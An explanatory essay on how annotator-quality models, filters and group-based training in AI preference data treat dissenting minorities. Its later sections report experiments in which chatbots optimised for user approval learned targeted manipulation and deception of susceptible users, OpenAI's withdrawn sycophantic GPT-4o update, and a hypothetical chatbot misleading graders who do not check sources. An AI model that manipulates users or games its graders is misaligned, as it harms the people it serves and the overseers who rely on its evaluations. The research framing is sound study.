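Many quality scores descend from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label, which each annotator reports with some rate of error. Neither the truths nor the error rates are known, so expectation-maximisation estimates both, much as it estimates groups in a mixture. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps. The expectation step holds the error rates fixed and estimates the true label of each item i:

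P(item i is truly k) ∝ πₖ ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k)

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, zᵢₘ is the label that annotator m gave item i, and θₘ(j | k) is how often m answers j when the true label is k. The maximisation step holds the estimated true labels fixed and recalculates θₘ(j | k) as the share of items with estimated true label k that m labelled j.

Suppose ten annotators label 100 chatbot replies. All ten call 40 of the replies harmful and another 40 safe. The remaining 20 make fun of a minority faith. Seven annotators call these safe, and three, who belong to that faith, call them harmful. The model initially assumes that both labels are equally common and that everyone is right 80 per cent of the time. Each vote shifts the odds by a factor of four, so the four-vote margin gives odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1, that a disputed reply is safe.

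The maximisation step penalises the three dissenters. The model now counts about 60 replies as truly safe. The dissenters labelled only 40 of those safe, so their estimated accuracy on safe replies falls to 67 per cent, while the other seven annotators' is nearly 100 per cent. In the next round, a dissenter's "harmful" vote lowers the odds that a reply is safe by a factor of only 3, while a "safe" vote from one of the seven raises them by a factor of about 500. The odds that a disputed reply is safe rise above 10¹⁷ to 1.

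The dissenters agree with the estimated truth on 80 of the 100 replies. A careless annotator who read 60 replies and guessed on the other 40 would, on average, agree with it just as often. But the careless annotator's errors would be scattered, while the dissenters agree with one another on every reply. The model describes each annotator separately, so it cannot represent this agreement. A developer who clustered the annotators before removing anyone would notice it, which is a good reason to infer groups, at least briefly.

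Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran the Dawid-Skene model on the two DICES datasets of safety ratings. The model put more than 99 per cent probability on a single label for 92 per cent of the conversations in one dataset and 98 per cent in the other. For conversations the model labelled safe, its estimates implied that annotators were right only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Kohli concludes that the model treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but accepts that anyone who believes each conversation has one true label could say the model worked correctly.

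That defence is reasonable for some tasks. If a social media company needs posts labelled under a written policy, a dissenting label may be wrong. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this the prescriptive approach, and adds that written guidelines let outsiders see which belief the labels encode. When annotators are asked which answer they personally prefer, a dissenting label can't be wrong in this way, because there is no policy to misapply.

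### Who the filters remove

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores separate spammers from people who disagree. The researchers needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were usable. One was the smaller DICES dataset, where earlier checks had marked 19 of 123 annotators as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. They ranked everyone by three common scores and removed the lowest-ranked.

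On the survey, no spam-detection score classified people more accurately than simply keeping everyone. On DICES, two of the three scores did slightly better than keeping everyone, and they worked best when they removed 2 to 4 per cent of annotators. Once a filter removed more than about 5 per cent, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the scores work best against people who click at random.

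A spammer can even get a higher agreement score than a dissenter. If the majority labels 90 per cent of replies safe, someone who always clicks "safe" without reading agrees with the majority 90 per cent of the time, more often than the three dissenters in the example do.

One of the tested scores, CrowdTruth, had done better in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019), which checked the work of 60 annotators by hand. But that study picked people with very high or very low scores, who are the easiest to judge. Fleisig and colleagues ranked all annotators and found that CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion more than the other scores.

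Filters can also remove a larger share of one protected group than another. In the sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied, Black annotators agreed with the majority slightly less than White annotators did. If agreement follows a bell curve within each group, a rule that drops everyone with a kappa below 0.1 would remove about 11 per cent of the White annotators and 15 per cent of the Black annotators.

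Removing annotators also changes the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did, so filtering out inconsistent annotators made the remaining pool stricter.

### What it costs the annotators

Some developers select annotators for agreement. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained a chatbot on separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, researchers screened about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answer key. They then sampled each batch of finished work and again required 90 per cent agreement. They recognised that aiming for complete agreement could add their own biases to the data. The makers of three of the datasets reviewed in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) excluded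 annotators whose labels were inconsistent with other annotators' labels.

Some annotators know about the risk. A woman who labels data for the platform Clickworker told Vice, in *Underpaid Workers Are Being Forced to Train Biased AI on Mechanical Turk*, that workers may be banned if their answers differ too much from everyone else's. She said she sometimes gives an answer she thinks is wrong to keep the job. Clickworker confirmed that it decides the correct answer by majority, but did not confirm that it bans people for disagreeing.

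Workers interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of labelling misogynistic tweets, also put the client's instructions ahead of their own judgment. One exception was a worker with a long record on the platform, who felt secure enough "to have your own stance". If this is typical, the recorded opinions of newer workers are the least reliable.

Rejected work does lasting damage because clients often admit only workers with a high approval rate. VoxEU reported that nearly nine in ten crowd workers in a 2017 International Labour Organization survey had had work rejected without pay, though some of those rejections may have been fair. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that quality fell substantially among workers with approval rates below 99 per cent, so the threshold has a sensible purpose, but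 unfair rejections also lower the rate. If the three dissenters had no earlier record and a client rejected each dissenter's 20 disputed labels as separate tasks, each would need another 1,900 approved tasks in a row to reach 99 per cent.

Newer methods can take work away from annotators before they have a chance to disagree. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predict which annotators will disagree with the majority about an image and cancel those assignments in advance to save money. They treat the minority answer as incorrect, which is often reasonable when annotators are identifying what an image shows. If the same method were applied to preferences, dissenting views would never be recorded, and the annotators would notice only that they were getting fewer tasks.

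A stored group label can make this worse. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) extends a Dawid-Skene type model with a bias for each demographic group, partly to handle annotators who have labelled very little. In the example, the model would assign a new annotator of the minority faith the dissenters' 67 per cent accuracy on safe replies before that person had labelled anything. The method is meant to improve the labels, and the argument that it could harm newcomers is about how a platform might use it.

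There is better evidence for the other harms to annotators. Workers have described penalties for disagreeing, and the experiment by Fleisig and colleagues shows that common filters remove genuine dissenters. Neither the workers' accounts nor the experiment includes data on how many annotators with a shared outlook lose their jobs after filtering, so it is still an inference that minorities with a shared outlook lose work more often.

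### When a model exaggerates the group it represents

A developer may keep the minority's labels and train a separate model on them. In a study of sexism labels, Mohammadi and colleagues found that this poses a different risk to the people the model is supposed to represent. They trained a copy of a language model for each of three annotator groups and compared how often the copies and the real annotators labeled tweets sexist.

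| Training | Least strict group (annotators: 21.5%) | Strictest group (annotators: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own labels only | 12.9% | 71.6% |
| Own labels mixed with shared and majority labels | 21.4% | 64.6% |
| The mixed version, then preference training on disputed tweets | 1.5% | 95.3% |
| The same, with pairs from undisputed tweets added | 22.8% | 55.0% |

The third row shows the exaggeration. For this step, the researchers used direct preference optimisation only on tweets where the groups disagreed. A lenient group might call 22 of 100 tweets sexist, made up of 20 of the 70 on which all the groups agree and 2 of the 30 on which they don't. In the disputed tweets used for training, it would say yes only 7 per cent of the time. Preference training then keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected labels, which exaggerates the group's leniency further.

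The smaller overshoot in the first row may come from majority voting inside each group. If three members each have a 30 per cent chance of calling a tweet sexist, and they decide independently, a majority will do so only 22 per cent of the time.

The same thing happened with Spanish tweets and with a second base model. In those three settings, the lenient group's model labelled no tweets sexist and the strict group's model labelled at least 99.7 per cent of them sexist. Making the penalty for moving away from the starting model five times as strong didn't solve the problem, but adding a shared signal did. This signal was either pairs from tweets on which all the groups agreed or a reward for matching the overall majority. Some models still missed their targets by several points.

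Part of the improvement from this remedy may come from showing each model all of its group's labels, including those on undisputed tweets, instead of only the labels where the group differs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the remedy as a team signal that holds the models together. A developer who trains only on disputed answers because they seem the most informative would make the same mistake of leaving out the labels that groups agree on.

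An overall score can hide the exaggeration. In one of the Spanish settings, the three polarised models voting together matched the majority better than any other version because the two extreme models cancelled each other out. To detect the exaggeration, an auditor has to compare each model with its own group.

The experiment used yes-or-no labels, and for the two smaller groups the "group majority" on a tweet was often one or two people. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot trained for religious annotators becomes more pious than they are, but the training method is the same.

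### Prompting a model to answer as a group

Developers can tell a model whom to imitate instead of training it to do so. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026) tested this on 23 open models. They asked each model to rate how intimate, offensive or polite a text was, first with no instruction about identity and then as, for example, a Black annotator or a woman with a college degree. They compared the model's probability distribution over five possible ratings with the ratings real annotators from that group had given.

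Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models, which had only learned to predict text. It made little difference on average to the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, although their predictions improved for White and male annotators and worsened for Black, Asian and female ones. The largest loss for a single trait occurred when these instruction-trained models were asked to rate offensiveness as Black annotators. Their predictions moved away from Black annotators' real ratings by the equivalent of shifting 30 per cent of the probability one step along the five-point scale.

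The next table shows how far each group's average rating actually differed from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the profile moved the instruction-trained models.

| Profile and task | Real difference | Movement caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Woman, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
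| Asian, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The profile exaggerated a real difference for Black and White annotators, produced a false one for women, and got the direction wrong for Asian annotators. Some apparent successes were accidental, because the models rated emails as much less polite than people did, and almost any profile that raised their ratings brought them closer to those of the group it named.

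Instruction training usually includes preference data, but the study can't show which part of the training is responsible. The reference groups were also small, with about six ratings per text across all annotators. Even so, the results cast doubt on any method that uses a model to stand in for a group, including Li and colleagues' use of GPT-4o to correct reward models. The same doubt applies if a developer discovers that an inferred group is mostly Muslim and prompts a model to "answer as a Muslim" instead of using the members' own choices.

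### When a model treats types of user differently

The purpose of personalisation is to treat people differently, and a chatbot that doesn't can be unhelpful or worse. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that advised a user who had said they were sober to hire a bartender. In the paper's remedy, a language model takes an ordinary preference pair and writes a one-sentence description of someone who might prefer the rejected answer, such as a person who likes concise information. A second model then learns to write answers for people who fit such descriptions. This training served uncommon needs better than standard training did, and eight people who wrote their own descriptions also preferred the resulting answers.

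Balepur and colleagues asked for needs and interests instead of protected traits to avoid stereotypes, but the resulting descriptions are only plausible guesses. Someone who picks "Pizza!" over "Go eat steak" might be vegetarian, or might like enthusiasm or short answers. A wrong guess does no harm in training data, where the description isn't tied to a real person, but it would be a false record if a company attached it to the person who made the choice.

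A more serious risk arises when the chatbot's reward is the user's approval. Suppose that 60 per cent of users approve of honest answers, and that manipulation raises approval to 90 per cent among the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible but lowers it to 10 per cent among everyone else. A chatbot that manipulates everyone gets 11.6 per cent approval. One that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 60.6 per cent, slightly more than an honest one, so training favours targeted manipulation.

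*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) reports an experiment with simulated users in which chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users and behave properly with the rest. This happened even when susceptible users made up only 2 per cent of the total. The chatbots needed no stored label because they could identify these users from their messages. Further safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

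In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed, which suggests that real feedback can push a chatbot towards pleasing people at their expense. But the flattery was general, and OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible users, so the evidence for targeted manipulation still comes only from experiments. Storing each user's type could make targeted manipulation worse, since the chatbot would no longer have to infer in each conversation who is susceptible.

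A chatbot can learn to treat the people who grade it during training differently in the same way. Some graders check an answer's sources and others don't. If the prompts reveal which kind of grader is likely to read the answer, the highest-scoring chatbot gives accurate answers to those who check and merely confident ones to those who don't. A test by expert graders would then miss the problem. Giving the chatbot each annotator's latent vector would make this easier, because the vector describes what that annotator rewards. The full scenario is hypothetical, but the experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that training can teach a chatbot to tell people apart and treat them differently.

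### Annotators who act together

Any rule that protects small groups gives people a reason to form one. The max-min rule, which trains a chatbot for the worst-off group whatever its size, is the most vulnerable to this. Suppose 30 of 1,000 annotators secretly agree to pick whichever answer recommends a certain brand, while the other 970 prefer answers without advertising. Because the 30 choose consistently, a mixture model can easily assign them their own group. If each group's benefit is 1 from its favoured answer and 0 from the other, the rule maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of an answer without advertising. The maximum is at p = 1/2, so the chatbot would recommend the brand half the time, whereas the 30 would lose a majority vote.

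Several obstacles limit what the 30 can do. A developer who fits only two or three groups may merge them with a larger group. The platform decides who judges what, so they may rarely see an answer that mentions the brand. Each must also pass the platform's identity and entry checks. If the developer weights groups by size, the 30 have about 3 per cent of the influence, but a genuine minority of 30 would be limited to the same share.

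Checking whether a group's choices predict its later choices won't expose coordinated annotators, because they pass that test easily. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining labels with other evidence, such as the time people spend on a task and their answers to questions with known answers. Records of when accounts opened could also help, but the developer would have to watch workers more closely and might mistake a community's shared views for coordination. For example, annotators of the same faith may agree about mockery of it without ever having spoken.

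This risk follows from the arithmetic of the rule and is so far only an argument.

### Which harms need a stored label

Deleting group assignments after training prevents some of these harms and has no effect on others.

| Harm | Best evidence | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A filter drops annotators who disagree | Workers' accounts and experiments | An annotator ID and a score |
| A new annotator inherits a group's reputation | Argument | A stored group label |
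| A group's model exaggerates its views | Experiment | Group labels during training |
| A demographic prompt produces a stereotype | Experiment | The name of a trait |
| A chatbot manipulates susceptible users | Experiment with simulated users | Clues in the conversation |
| A chatbot pleases each type of grader | Argument | Clues in the prompt, or a latent vector |
| Coordinated annotators gain influence | Argument | Group labels during training |

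Only the harm to new annotators depends on keeping the group labels. Deleting the labels also prevents a manager from using them later to assign work, but it does not affect a filter that scores annotators individually.
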